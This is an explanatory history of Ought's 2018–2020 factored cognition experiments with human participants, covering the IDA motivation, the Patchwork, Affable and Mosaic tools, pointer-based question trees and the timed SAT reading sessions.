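# Ought's Factored Cognition Experiments with Human Participants, 2018–2020

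## The question Ought set out to test

Factored cognition is a way of solving a problem by splitting it into many small, mostly self-contained tasks and giving them to workers who do not know the whole. Ought, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, studied it in its main project. Between 2018 and early 2020, Ought had people act as the workers. They answered exam questions about texts, solved programming puzzles and judged other people's answers, under rules that limited what each person could read or how long they could work.

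Ought's interest in the question came from AI safety. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a method for training very capable AI systems whose reasoning people would still endorse. IDA works only if people can break difficult thinking into small pieces. Whether they can was an open question in 2018, and people could start testing it long before any machine could.

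### A hundred assistants

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's introductory page, starts with what a person can do in 15 minutes with a computer. They can look up facts, do sums and weigh a few considerations, but they probably cannot learn enough about a branch of physics they have never heard of to answer a question about it. Ought then supposes that the person can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves during that time. The copies are just as capable and motivated and also have 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that their answers come back immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. The next step gives each of the 100 copies 100 assistants of its own, and the process can continue.

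The tree grows very quickly. With *n* levels of delegation the bottom level holds 100ⁿ copies, and the whole tree holds (100ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)/99 workers, counting the person at the top. Some simple arithmetic on Ought's figures gives the scale:

| Levels of delegation | Workers | Total thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 101 | about 25 hours |
| 2 | 10,101 | about 2,500 hours |
| 3 | 1,010,101 | about 252,500 hours |

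At 2,000 hours to a working year, the last row comes to about 126 years of labour, while the person at the top still spends a quarter of an hour. This differs from one person thinking for 126 years because no worker works for more than fifteen minutes, so nobody slowly builds up an understanding of the subject. Ought wanted to find out how much that loss matters.

Christiano calls the tree with no size limit HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Beth Barnes, a researcher who gave Ought regular feedback on its experiments, explained the idea on the podcast AXRP (2021). One way to model a good answer is as the answer a person would give with more thought and resources. HCH makes this specific by letting the person ask copies of themselves subquestions, and the copies can do the same.

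### Working without the big picture

A real experiment has no fast copies, so each task goes to a different person. Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, described the basic unit, the workspace, in a talk on the project given in April and May 2018. A workspace is the screen for one question, where a worker can write notes, ask subquestions and send a reply. The worker sees the question, any material that came with it and the answers to their own subquestions, which together make up the worker's context. They do not see the question that gave rise to theirs, or what the other workers are doing. A budget limits the work that can go into each workspace, and the worker decides how to divide it among subquestions.

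Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a March 2018 review of the technical background, gives a small example in which the root question, the one at the top of the tree, is "What is 351 * 5019?" The first worker asks for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019 and receives 1,505,700 and 250,950. The first worker then asks a third worker to add these to 5019, and replies with 1,761,669. The worker who multiplied by 300 didn't need to know about the larger problem, which is what Ought means by a self-contained task. Arithmetic is about the easiest place to find such tasks.

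Members of ordinary teams also divide labour, but they know what the project is for, notice when a request makes no sense, ask colleagues what they meant, and use what they learned earlier in later work. Factored cognition deliberately removes nearly all of this. Stuhlmüller argued that if each workspace is short and isolated, no one can build up hidden understanding over time, and anything passed from one piece of thinking to the next must be in writing.

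There is a second way to chain short contributions. The taxonomy writes H for a worker with 15 minutes and x for the task. Three workers in sequence are then

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

where each worker receives the task, the number of turns left and the previous worker's partial answer. The innermost call runs first and starts from a blank ("init"). Here everyone sees the task itself, and only time and the quality of the notes hold them back. The tree of subquestions is recursion, while this is iteration, and Ought went on to test both with people. In either case data too large for a worker to read can travel as pointers, short references that the worker opens only when needed.

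### What the training method needs

Most AI training rewards a system for its results and leaves its way of reaching decisions implicit. In the talk, Stuhlmüller worried that good results alone give little assurance about what a system is trying to do. He wanted to supervise the reasoning as well, which requires reasoning in a form that a machine can learn from. The only concrete way Ought knew to get such reasoning was to record people as they deliberate through explicit actions in narrow contexts. A model can learn to imitate such steps, and Ought can then repeatedly apply what the model has learned.

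IDA turns this into a training loop:

1. A person answers questions with the help of a few assistants, at first other people. The group is slower than one person but more capable. This is amplification.
2. Developers train a model to give the answers that the group would give, at a fraction of the time. This is distillation.
3. Copies of the new model take over as the assistants, and the loop repeats.

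The second step, distillation, keeps the tree from growing with each round. In Stuhlmüller's illustration each worker has two assistants, so *n* rounds of amplification without distillation need a tree on the order of 2ⁿ workspaces. Ten rounds would take 2,047 workspaces for a single question. With distillation, each round needs a tree of only three, and the final model approximates what the large tree would have returned (the counts are calculated from his example). Automating most of the individual steps would not be enough. If machines handled 90% of the workspaces in the three-level tree above, people would still have to handle about 101,000 of them, which is why he said that automation has to replace whole subtrees.

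The talk presents two requirements for decomposition as questions. First, can many short, isolated contributions match what one person can do over a long time, for essentially all important tasks? Second, if they can, does adding more and larger trees eventually beat every other systematic way of solving problems? The first matters because a model would gain little from imitating a method that does worse than a single thoughtful person. The second matters because a safe method that produces weak systems would lose out to less careful methods.

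In theory, a tree of workspaces with pointers can run any algorithm, and workers can carry out each step without understanding the whole. Stuhlmüller argued that the difficulty is coming up with the algorithm, because workers must do that in short, isolated steps too. He picked out the cases that looked worst for his own project. One was a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook, which a reader solves with concepts that took weeks to form. Another was a puzzle whose solution comes in the shower the next morning. A third was checking a politician's claim, where people adjust an overall impression that they could not easily put into words.

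Reliability is a further problem. If each of 101 workers is right 99% of the time, their mistakes are independent and any one mistake spoils the result, the tree gives a correct answer only about 36% of the time. This is a worst case, since attentive workers catch some errors. Ought's taxonomy makes the general point that the chance of a failure somewhere rises with the number of workers, so a useful scheme has to increase reliability along with capability. Christiano was not especially optimistic either, and in *Capability amplification*, an essay reposted in January 2019, he rated this problem as less tractable than the others on his research agenda.

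All of this concerns capability, or whether the tree can produce good answers. Alignment, or whether the resulting system is trying to do what people want, is a separate matter. The two are easy to confuse because the safety case for IDA relies on small steps, so that any bad outcome would have to come about through a sequence of steps that people endorsed. Stuhlmüller called this a better starting point but far from a guarantee. A tree can go wrong even though no step in it looks wrong, and the failure may go unnoticed because nobody sees the whole tree. Stuhlmüller also considered it an open question what instructions the workers would need for a very large system to remain corrigible, meaning open to correction by the people in charge of it.

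Distillation adds another gap. In a later comment on the talk, Stuhlmüller noted that the trained model copies only the tree's answers, because there would be far too many individual steps to imitate directly. Somebody would still have to verify that the model reaches those answers in a way faithful to the tree. In the same comment he defined factored cognition more narrowly, as the research question of whether and how complex cognitive tasks break down into small, meaningful pieces, and wrote that "it's not an approach to alignment on its own". A positive result from Ought's experiments would therefore have removed one obstacle to IDA but not the others. A firm negative result would have hurt the case for IDA more than a positive one would have helped it.

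### Why people, and what they did

Ought used human workers because, as it wrote in its October 2019 progress update, machine learning systems were "not advanced enough to do open-ended reasoning". It had some evidence for this from training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to break numerical estimation questions into parts. The model's steps matched those of people 15% of the time. In the long term, Ought planned to automate the participants' work bit by bit. Its approach also fitted a wider call for research on the human side of AI alignment. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which made that call in 2019, lists Ought's project among earlier work that combined social science with AI research.

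Human workers are an imperfect stand-in because they arrive with a language, general knowledge and common sense, which make the method look better than it is. Stuhlmüller pointed out in the talk that a system meant to exceed human ability cannot rely on most of this knowledge and would need to build up concepts through explicit steps. He later admitted that his examples, such as rough numerical estimates, made decomposition look easier than that. Success with people on everyday questions is thus weaker evidence for the long-run proposal than it seems, although it does bear directly on whether ordinary tasks can be decomposed.

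Ought ran two kinds of experiments. In factored generation, workers split up the job of producing an answer. For example, a participant asked "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" had to return a list of nouns. In factored evaluation, workers split up the job of judging answers that experts had already produced. For the noun question, a participant chose the better of two proposed answers, "dog" and "cat" in Ought's example. Stuhlmüller matched the two kinds to different ways of carrying out distillation. Generation corresponds to imitation learning, in which a model copies demonstrations, and evaluation to reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained to get a high score. Ought moved from generation to evaluation in March 2019.

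| Strand | When | What participants did | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions in Mosaic, a web app | Late 2018 | Answered questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, through trees of subquestions | Generation |
| Relay, a second web app | Late 2018 | Worked on programming puzzles in turns of ten minutes | Generation, in sequence |
| Judge and two experts | From March 2019 | Chose between an honest and a malicious expert's answers about a text they could not read in full | Evaluation |
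| Arguments about film reviews | Published January 2020 | Rated a single step of an argument without seeing the others | Evaluation |

### People and money

Before founding Ought, Stuhlmüller was a researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab. Ought reported in its update on the first half of 2018 that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had recommended $525,000 in general support. Together with a separate grant from Christiano, the money was meant to pay for three or four new staff over the following years. Open Philanthropy said it thought the topic was important and neglected, and that it trusted Christiano's judgement of Ought's plans. Christiano was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors and sat on Ought's board with the AI researcher Owain Evans, so he was not an outside evaluator. In the second half of the year, the Future of Life Institute granted Ought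 $225,000 over two years and the EA Long-Term Future Fund granted it $10,000.

Ought relied on contractors for most of 2018. It credits the first version of Mosaic to Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber, and Patchwork, a command-line prototype, to Ben Weinstein-Raun. Zak Miller then rebuilt much of Mosaic, Ben Goldhaber ran the Relay experiments, and Derek Elkins joined as a research engineer in November. William Saunders, a University of Toronto student who had visited in September 2018, became a research intern in May 2019 and stayed to lead the machine learning projects. Jungwon Byun became chief operating officer in June. Saunders, Byun, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Ben Rachbach carried out the film review study of January 2020. Rachbach had originally joined to run operations.

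Little of this appeared in journals. Ought planned from the start to publish online and to write academic papers only when they were clearly worth the extra effort, and Open Philanthropy treated any papers as a bonus. The record therefore consists mostly of Ought's own updates. The fuller public account of Relay, one of the four strands, came late. LessWrong's *Ought*, a forum index of posts about the organisation, dates Goldhaber and Evans's article on Relay to July 2020.

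### What would have counted as success

By mid-2018 Ought had run only informal tests in which one user did everything. It next wanted to find out, with about five participants, how much harder decomposition is under "true isolation" than when one person breaks down the whole question alone. That person remembers the root question while working on the smallest subquestion, and the method has to do without that help.

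Ought called the multi-user runs at the end of that year "exploratory experiments", meant to improve the apps, the strategies and the choice of questions, not to give substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. The near-term goal was for groups to reliably solve "simple" problems in a factored way. In his update, Stuhlmüller wrote that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the experiments had probably not yet reached the hard core of the problem. The Mosaic runs took only about 50 hours of participants' time and the Relay runs about 47. The total of about 97 hours would staff fewer than four of the one-level trees in the thought experiment.

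Failure was harder to define than success, because a group that did not solve its question might have met a problem that does not decompose, or might equally have lacked practice or run out of time. In its 2018 update, Ought attributed most of the unfinished reading questions to the one-hour limit. The 2019 experiments had a clearer target, which was for a judge with limited context to pick the honest answer consistently, even against a very strong malicious expert. Ought reported that it had not yet shown this by October of that year. The film review study, which Ought again labelled exploratory, set a test for later work, which was whether accuracy rises as arguments get deeper while each judge still sees only one step.

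## Software for passing questions between people: Patchwork, Affable and Mosaic

To run experiments like these, Ought needed software that shows each worker only one question from the tree, returns answers to the workspaces that need them, and lets workers pass on material too long to read. In 2018 it released three programs for recursive question-answering.

| Program | Written by | Form | Replays recorded human actions | Used in the group experiments |
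|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Ozzie Gooen and Andrew Schreiber, later Zak Miller | Web app, TypeScript | No | Yes |
| Patchwork | Ben Weinstein-Raun | Command line, Python | Yes | No |
| Affable | Derek Elkins | Command line, Haskell | Yes | No |

The last two columns matter for interpreting the results. Ought put much of its design effort into letting software take over steps that people had already done once, but the participants used the program that lacked this feature.

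### How a question moves through the tree

Stuhlmüller presented Ought's underlying model in a May 2018 talk. A worker looks at a context, which in the software is a fixed snapshot of one workspace, and takes one action. They can ask a subquestion, edit their notes in a scratchpad, or reply. The software then produces the resulting snapshots. If the worker asks a subquestion, it produces one snapshot of the same workspace with a reference to the subquestion added, and one of a new workspace that contains only the subquestion. When somebody replies in the new workspace, the answer appears in the parent workspace next to the subquestion.

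Stuhlmüller called the worker's part of this the human policy, a map from contexts to actions, and the software's part the transition function. The human policy has no memory. The snapshot must contain everything the worker needs to know, because a different person may see that workspace next.

That arrangement solves the problem of workers having to wait for answers. In the thought experiment with a hundred fast copies, answers come back at once, but real people take minutes. Ought considered three responses in its March 2018 taxonomy. Pausing the waiting worker's clock gives them extra time to think, which breaks the time limit the whole project depends on. Making them write a small program in advance to combine the answers restricts what they can do with the answers. Ought preferred to pause the clock and also change the worker, so that one person handles the workspace up to the first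 subquestion and another takes over when the answer is in. Anything the first person understood but did not write down is then lost, but Ought thought this was probably acceptable as long as workers could leave notes.

Pointers let people pass on long material without writing it out in a message. Without them, all information has to be written out in questions and answers, and a group could not even sort a list of a million entries, because nobody could send the list to the first worker. In Ought's notation, the asker puts square brackets around part of a message, and the recipient sees a numbered label in its place. If the asker brackets both numbers in "What is 300 × 5019?", the recipient reads "What is #1 × #2?" The recipient can open #2 to see 5019, and can also ask somebody else "Is #1 equal to 1?" without opening #1.

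A long text becomes a chain of pointers. In Ought's example of a novel, opening a pointer shows one sentence and another pointer to the rest of the book. Answers can also be pointers, so a worker can ask for an essay, receive one too long for them to read, and pass it on.

The data behind a pointer never changes. Ought chose this to give workers a simple duty, which is to return whatever is most useful to the person who asked. If workers could alter material that others elsewhere in the tree were using, it would be much less clear how they should behave.

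### Counting a list that nobody reads

The taxonomy includes a sketch of how workers could find the length of a list. The two-word example and the counts below are added here for illustration. Suppose the list holds "plum" and "fig", and that opening a list shows either nothing or two pointers, one to the first item and one to the rest. Pointer numbers restart in each workspace. Under Ought's sketch, the tree needs ten workspaces.

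| Workspace | Question on the screen | What else the worker sees | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the length of list #1? | "No" from workspace 2, and unopened answers #2, #3 and #4 from workspaces 3, 4 and 10 | #4 |
| 2 | Is #1 empty? | Opens #1 and finds an item, #2, and a list, #3 | No |
| 3 | What is the remainder of list #1? | Opens #1 and finds an item, #2, and a list, #3 | #3 |
| 4 | What is the length of list #1? | "No" from workspace 5, and unopened answers #2, #3 and #4 from workspaces 6, 7 and 9 | #4 |
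| 5 | Is #1 empty? | Opens #1 and finds an item, #2, and a list, #3 | No |
| 6 | What is the remainder of list #1? | Opens #1 and finds an item, #2, and a list, #3 | #3 |
| 7 | What is the length of list #1? | "Yes" from workspace 8 | 0 |
| 8 | Is #1 empty? | Opens #1 and finds an empty list | Yes |
| 9 | What is 1 + #1? | Opens #1 and finds 0 | 1 |
| 10 | What is 1 + #1? | Opens #1 and finds 1 | 2 |

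The worker in workspace 1, the root, asks whether the list is empty, then asks for the remainder of the list, the remainder's length, and that length plus one. They send back the result, #4, without opening it. Only the person who posed the root question opens it and finds the number 2. Nobody in the tree has seen "plum" or "fig". The worker in workspace 4 sees the same screen as the worker in workspace 1, although their list is shorter, and can't tell that they are one level further down.

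Counting a list of two items this way takes ten workspaces, and a list of *n* items takes 4*n* + 2. In the talk, Stuhlmüller accepted very inefficient computations as long as each one was correct in meaning, because a trained model would eventually replace the tree of workspaces.

Pointers also have a less obvious drawback. In the example, if the worker in workspace 3 misunderstood "remainder" and returned the first item instead, the worker in workspace 1 would pass the mistake on, since they do not open #2. Pointers shorten a worker's reading by hiding material, which also hides any mistakes in it. A careful worker can ask somebody to check the material, but this takes more workspaces.

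### The options in the taxonomy

Recursion and pointers are enough in theory to carry out any computation. Most of the other mechanisms in Ought's taxonomy are there to make the work easier for people or catch their errors.

One of them is editing, which lets workers overwrite what is in the workspace. In a plain workspace, they can only add to it. In Ought's example, a worker estimating how many dimes would fill a bathtub no longer needs to see the volume of a dime, so they replace it with the results of trying five approaches to the problem. This keeps the workspace short, but the next worker sees only the latest version.

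Persistence keeps every workspace open after its answer is sent. Ought worried that under plain recursion a single mistake by the person at the top spoils the result, and that answers cannot be changed once sent. With persistence, a question such as "How many cars are there in the U.S.?" can start with the answer "I don't know", and successive workers improve that answer a little at a time. When an answer changes, the software marks the parent workspace as stale, meaning that somebody should look at it again. It also marks a subquestion's workspace when a worker rewords the subquestion. Allocating workers remains a problem, because any workspace could be the next one to work on, and workers cannot choose between them when each sees only one.

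Internal dialog would let a worker send follow-up questions to the same helper. After asking the size of an American football field, for example, the worker could ask "What about a soccer field?" and the helper would understand the question from context. The worker could also return the helper to their state before the second question and ask a different follow-up. Since a person can't be reset this way as software can, in practice a new person would have to read the earlier exchange and continue from there.

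Reflection gives a worker a pointer to the tree itself, so they can ask other workers how the tree has used its budget or which unit of measurement the person further up needs. Ought proposed it as a remedy for trees that go wrong even though no single step looks wrong. But Ought was unsure it would work, because reasoning about a very large computation in small pieces is itself the kind of hard problem the system is supposed to solve, and workers may not manage it without already having reflection.

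In meta-execution, the most radical of the mechanisms, another tree chooses each action in place of the worker viewing the workspace. It answers the question "What action should we take in context #1?", with the context hidden behind layers of pointers that can go down to single letters. No worker needs to see the whole situation, and if seeing it would make a person act badly, they can have it examined in fragments instead. Every small decision requires its own tree.

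Finally, a system may have to respond to changes that happen while it works, such as new messages from a user. Ought suggested that after each message the system could put the conversation transcript behind a pointer and rerun the whole tree to decide what to write next. With persistent workspaces, only the parts that depend on the new message would need to be redone.

Ought's *Networks of Workspaces* describes which features from the taxonomy the organisation planned to use, and in what order. The first stage was to combine recursion, pointers, edits and persistence, with caching (reusing stored answers) to save labour. Interaction with users would come next, then reflection. Ought preferred recursion to a simple sequence of workers because it is easier to imitate a sequence with a tree than the reverse. It added edits and persistence because they reduce what each worker is responsible for,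 and because recursive question-answering without them had proved difficult in the page author's experience.

Ought left out internal dialog because it conflicted with edits and added little once workers had pointers, since people don't build up much understanding in a few minutes. It postponed meta-execution because the method takes a lot of work for every ordinary action and needs a basic system that already runs smoothly.

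Ought left open an empirical question about reflection, a tree's ability to examine itself. At some size, trees begin to fail without reflection, but they must also reach a certain size before they can examine anything. If the second size is larger than the first, Ought wrote, "we are in trouble". Nobody could settle the question without trees far larger than those Ought had.

The later programs did not match this plan closely. Mosaic let users edit trees but had no caching. Patchwork had caching and a weak form of reflection, but its snapshots were permanent, so it had neither edits nor persistence. Ought had called the plan a best guess and a tentative target, and building Patchwork changed Ought's view of the design problems.

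### Patchwork and the replay of human actions

The public code repository for Ought's *Patchwork* describes a program meant as a model for a later web app with many users. A user types in a root question and then receives one context after another. Each context can have four parts: a pointer to the workspace it came from, the question, a scratchpad, and the subquestions asked so far. The question, the scratchpad and the wording of the subquestions are visible from the start. The answers to the subquestions are locked, and so are the workspaces that produced them. The user has four commands:

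- `ask` sends off a subquestion.
- `scratch` replaces the contents of the scratchpad.
- `unlock` opens a pointer, which creates a new context with that material visible.
- `reply` answers the question.

Patchwork records each time a user opens a pointer, as it does their other actions, so its records show exactly what the user could see when they made each decision. A program that displayed the whole text could not provide this information.

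The program also uses lazy evaluation, meaning it puts off work until somebody needs the result. A user can ask three questions in a row and put the unopened answer to one into the next. The user has to wait only when unlocking an answer that is not yet ready.

Replay relies on the assumption that a person is a pure function from contexts to actions, meaning that the same screen always leads to the same decision. Patchwork's scheduler, which hands out work, stores every context with the action a user took there. When an identical context comes up again, the scheduler repeats the stored action without showing the context to anyone. In the repository's demonstration, the question is whether a list is sorted, and the program gradually takes over the repetitive comparisons.

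Pointers make identical contexts much more common. If the list were written out in the question, each new list would produce a new context, and the program would have to ask a person every time. With a pointer, the worker sees "What is the length of list #1?" whatever the list contains. In the ten-workspace example, the program would complete workspaces 4, 5 and 6 entirely by replay, because the first three workers had already dealt with the same screens.

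The saving grows with the length of the list. A list of 1,000 items needs 4,002 workspaces by the recipe above. A handful of recorded actions is enough to answer every question about length, emptiness and remainder, for any list. But the sums keep changing, because a worker has to open the number to add to it, so people still have to do about 1,000 different additions once each. A second list of 1,000 items would need no human work, even if its items were entirely different. These counts are again calculated from Ought's sketch. Splitting the numbers into digits behind pointers, which Stuhlmüller suggested for very large numbers, would also reduce the number of additions.

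Replay helps far less with reading. To decide what a sentence implies, a worker must open it, which adds its words to the context. That context will recur only if the same sentence comes up again with the same question and the same notes. Two workers who ask the same thing in different words also create two contexts, which Patchwork cannot treat as one. Ought's taxonomy mentions, as a possible later improvement, software that learns when two questions mean the same thing.

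The pure-function assumption is also false. Stuhlmüller acknowledged this in the talk, calling the idea that all the humans are essentially identical "obviously false". Two people often respond differently to the same screen. Replay keeps whichever response came first, so a mistake recorded early would recur whenever the same context came up. The assumption does the least harm in cases like the list, where one action is plainly right, but workers also need the least judgement in those cases.

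Ought warned users to expect bugs in Patchwork and thought the program's concepts were probably not powerful enough for a complete version of HCH, Christiano's unlimited tree. Patchwork had no budgets, and adding them would have interfered with replay, because a workspace with 40 units left would count as different from an otherwise identical one with 41. In the repository, Ought suggested showing budgets only to the nearest power of ten, as Christiano had done in some of his own programs, or hiding the budget behind a pointer. Patchwork also had no way to mark a subquestion as failed, so it could produce a question such as "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?"

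After the replay of exact repeats, Stuhlmüller wanted software that predicts what a person would do in a new context and abstains when its confidence is low. Ought studied this separately in 2018, in a project with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute called *Predicting Slow Judgments*. Participants gave the probability that political statements and rough numerical estimates were true, several times for each statement, with more time to think each time. The researchers then tried to predict the slow judgements from mostly quick ones. The dataset was poorly suited to this, and two team members who made predictions by hand did about as well as simple models. Ought concluded that it had gained little scientifically for the labour involved, which included about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time. It set the work aside until it could use data from factored cognition itself, so for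 the time being its software could automate only exact repeats.

### Affable and the lambda-calculus test

Affable, which Elkins wrote in the second half of 2018, was Patchwork's successor and had a similar command-line interface. Its main advance was turning people's recorded actions into a program. Ought described it as in effect an interpreter for a simple programming language whose code people supply as needed. When the program reaches a situation it has no instruction for, it prompts a person, and the person's action becomes the instruction for that situation. Users can then export the accumulated instructions as reasonably readable Haskell. For the list example, the exported code would have to state that an empty list has length 0 and any other list has length 1 plus the length of its remainder.

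Such code is much easier to check for errors than a log of thousands of individual clicks. Affable also stored all its data in an SQL database, which other programs can query. Ought expected this to make it easier to diagnose problems, add reflection and distillation, and later move to a web app.

Elkins tested the program on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language from mathematical logic that can express any computation. Every expression in it is a variable, a function, or a function applied to an argument. For example, λx.x is the function that returns its argument. Evaluating an expression means carrying out its applications until a final value remains.

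Elkins acted out a standard procedure for evaluating these expressions, the CEK machine, through questions and answers. The machine keeps track of three things: the expression it is working on, the values of the variables so far, and what remains to be done afterwards. He asked what each of two expressions evaluates to and worked through the subquestions:

- (λx.x)(λy.y), which applies the do-nothing function to another do-nothing function, and evaluates to λy.y.
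- (λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z), which takes two arguments and keeps the first, and evaluates to λw.w.

After these two, Affable could evaluate every further expression without a person, including expressions that loop for ever and exponentiation on Church numerals, which represent numbers as functions. Elkins read the learned behaviour as code and confirmed that it was correct.

It seems surprising that two examples are enough, but between them they appear to cover the situations the machine can meet. The first contains all three kinds of expression, and the machine finds the variable it needs at once. In the second, two variables have values and the machine has to pass over the more recent one to reach the right one. It also has to put one unfinished application aside while it deals with another. Longer expressions repeat these steps in other orders. (Ought reported the result without this explanation,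 which follows from how the machine works.)

The test showed that a finite amount of human work in the software can automate a computation of any length, if the work follows a definite procedure and pointers keep irrelevant details off the screen. Ought had argued this in theory, and Elkins produced a working example.

The result means much less for questions in ordinary language. Elkins was following a known procedure, the CEK machine, which computer scientists had devised long before. Workers in a factored cognition experiment have to come up with a procedure themselves, which Stuhlmüller had named as the difficult part. A lambda calculus expression also has one of three forms, and the form alone determines the next step, but English sentences have no comparable short list of forms. To tell whether a reviewer's remark is praise or sarcasm, a worker has to open the text, which creates a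 new context. Ought had acknowledged in March 2018 that caching without meta-execution could never fully automate responses in new contexts.

### Mosaic and the job of the scheduler

Mosaic, like Patchwork, dates from the first half of 2018. Gooen and Schreiber's first version let users build and edit trees of questions and answers with pointers in a browser. It could not distribute work among several people, so Ought planned to have a human manager assign the tasks in its first multi-person runs.

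The manager's job proved harder than Ought had expected. Ought did not explain why in detail, but the pace of the later sessions may have been one reason. Seven to ten people took part, generally with 90 seconds for each workspace, so a manager would have had to assign a new workspace about every nine to thirteen seconds. Each time, the manager would have needed to know who was free, which workspaces other people had open, and which subquestions already had answers.

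In the second half of 2018, Miller replaced the manager with an automatic scheduler, which Ought said made experiments with several users possible. According to Ought, the scheduler made sure that two people never worked on the same workspace at once, that work was spread evenly across the root questions, and that subquestions were resolved before the workspaces they came from, so nobody received a workspace that was still waiting for answers. Miller also made Mosaic turn any text in square brackets into something a worker could pass on, and added time budgets, character limits and oracles, all of which shaped the reading experiments.

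The list has no rule to keep someone who has worked on one part of a tree from working on another. In the talk, Stuhlmüller's guarantee against hidden understanding depended on showing each workspace to a different user. With at most ten participants, somebody must have worked on at least two workspaces in any tree that had more than ten. A participant who remembered an earlier workspace could use that knowledge in a later one, and the record in Mosaic would not show it. This probably helped the groups somewhat, which would make the sessions a slightly easier test than the method's definition implies.

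In the long run, Ought wanted the question-answering system to schedule its own work by answering questions such as "Which workspace should we show next to user #312?" Stuhlmüller considered this a good small example of meta-reasoning, in which workers reason about how to approach a problem as well as about the problem itself. He expected meta-reasoning to be critical to factored cognition's prospects. Mosaic's scheduler instead followed fixed rules.

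By mid-2018, after working on Patchwork, Ought thought it perhaps should have worked out the concepts on the command line before building a graphical app like Mosaic. It expected to rewrite large parts of Mosaic and resolved to do more conceptual work before writing software. It also planned to postpone extensive experiments until it had a web app with cache-based automation, though it admitted in the same update that it should already have run basic experiments with several people.

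The web app with automation did not arrive in 2018. Ought ran its first group experiments in Mosaic and Relay, the lighter app for working in turns, because these could supply evidence while the more elaborate systems were still in development. This weakens the case that Mosaic came too early, since Ought would have had no reading experiments to learn from that year if it had waited for the foundations. But without automation, a person had to handle every workspace, including steps identical to ones a colleague had just done. This was probably a small loss for exam questions, because replay helps little with reading. It would have mattered more for the finer decompositions that Ought wanted to move towards, in which workers follow something closer to an algorithm.

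Mosaic's design became a problem again in 2019, this time because it was built around factored generation and suited the new factored evaluation experiments less well. By October Ought had started on Mosaic2, a more flexible app that would let a team specify the kinds of interaction it wanted and run generation, evaluation or debate experiments without building a separate program for each. Miller and Schreiber worked on better ways to match participants to tasks, and on describing a whole experiment concisely as a set of state transition functions. These were similar to the transition function in the 2018 talk, but the experimenter could now change them.

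Mosaic2 was still in development at that point. Ought said it had met its earlier goal of merging Mosaic, Affable and possibly Relay into one app, but it described a tool for setting up experiments with people.

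## Answering exam reading questions under time and character limits

Ought ran its first group experiments in Mosaic in late 2018. About once a week, seven to ten people met online for an hour and tried to answer questions about texts that none of them had time to read properly. They came from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, a non-profit doing theoretical AI safety work) and similar organisations. Ought counted seven sessions and about 50 hours of participants' time, including discussion of strategy and problems with the app, so attendance was probably close to seven per session.

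In all but one session, the questions came from the reading part of the SAT, where a test-taker reads a passage of several hundred words and picks one of four answers to each question about it. One person needs 5–10 minutes to answer such a question. Staff of AI research organisations can answer these questions on their own, so if a group of them failed, the cause was more likely the method or the time limit than a lack of ability.

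### Time budgets

Each workspace in Mosaic at first had a time budget. Working in the workspace used up the budget, and a worker who asked a subquestion could give it some of the remaining time.

Suppose a root question starts with a budget of 15 minutes. The first worker takes 90 seconds to read it and write four subquestions, and gives each subquestion three minutes. That leaves 90 seconds to choose an answer once the replies are in. A worker who receives a three-minute subquestion can spend all of that time answering it, or use half and give the rest to further subquestions. The total work on the tree can't exceed 15 minutes, however many people take part, because every minute given to a subquestion comes out of the asker's budget.

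In six of the seven sessions, participants worked under time limits, generally 90 seconds per workspace. That was enough time to read a paragraph and write a sentence about it, but not to read the whole passage and think about the question.

### How a passage question splits

Ought recorded the group's work on each question as a tree. Its second session had five root questions and so produced five trees. The tree described here is not one of them. It is an invented illustration, built on a published SAT practice question about a passage from George Eliot's novel *Silas Marner*. Silas, a miserly weaver, loses his hoard of gold to a thief and then adopts a child called Eppie. The question asks for the best description of a technique the narrator uses to represent his character before the adoption. In shortened form, the four answers are:

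- A: the narrator depicts the gold as requiring certain behaviour from Silas.
- B: the narrator describes the gold as seeming to reproduce on its own.
- C: the narrator contrasts his present behaviour towards his neighbours with his past behaviour.
- D: the narrator implies that he cannot recall life before Eppie.

The correct answer is A. Suppose the passage has six paragraphs of about 100 words each, and the first worker decides to have every answer checked separately.

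| Level | What a worker there sees | Workspaces |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The exam question, its four answers, and the passage as an unopened pointer | 1 |
| Answers | For example, "Does passage #1 describe a man's gold as requiring certain behaviour from him?" | 4 |
| Paragraphs | For example, "Does paragraph #1 describe a man's gold as requiring certain behaviour from him?" | 24 |

One of the 24 workers at the bottom reads a paragraph about how Silas's gold led him to weave for longer and longer, and replies yes. If all the others reply no, the person at the root can choose A without reading any of Eliot's text.

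The tree has 29 workspaces. At 90 seconds each, they take about 44 minutes of work, four to nine times what one person needs, assuming nobody makes a mistake or has to ask again. Much of the extra time is spent reading the passage four times, once for each answer. The first worker could avoid this by asking, for each paragraph, which of the four answers it supports. That takes seven workspaces and about 10 minutes, but it shows every worker nearly the whole exam question, which the experiment was meant to prevent.

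Answer C is harder to check this way, because the passage might describe the past in its second paragraph and the present in its fifth. Two workers who each see one of those paragraphs would both truthfully reply that it contains no contrast, and the error would come from how somebody split the question. The word "best" also causes trouble, because if workers reply yes for two answers, the person at the root has to compare them without having read the text.

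Ought kept using this kind of breakdown in its later work with language models. An example in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session with the organisation, starts from "Was this a double-blind study?" One branch goes from whether there was a placebo to which paragraphs relate to placebos, and then to whether a particular paragraph states that there was one. Finding the relevant paragraphs first would also save work in the *Silas Marner* tree, because nobody would need to check paragraphs that don't mention gold for answers A and B.

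### From seconds to characters

Ought concluded that a 90-second limit forces people to divide up a problem, but that the "frantic action" it causes might make the problem harder than necessary. Ought became more optimistic about limiting what passes in and out of a workspace, for example to 400 characters of reading and 400 of writing.

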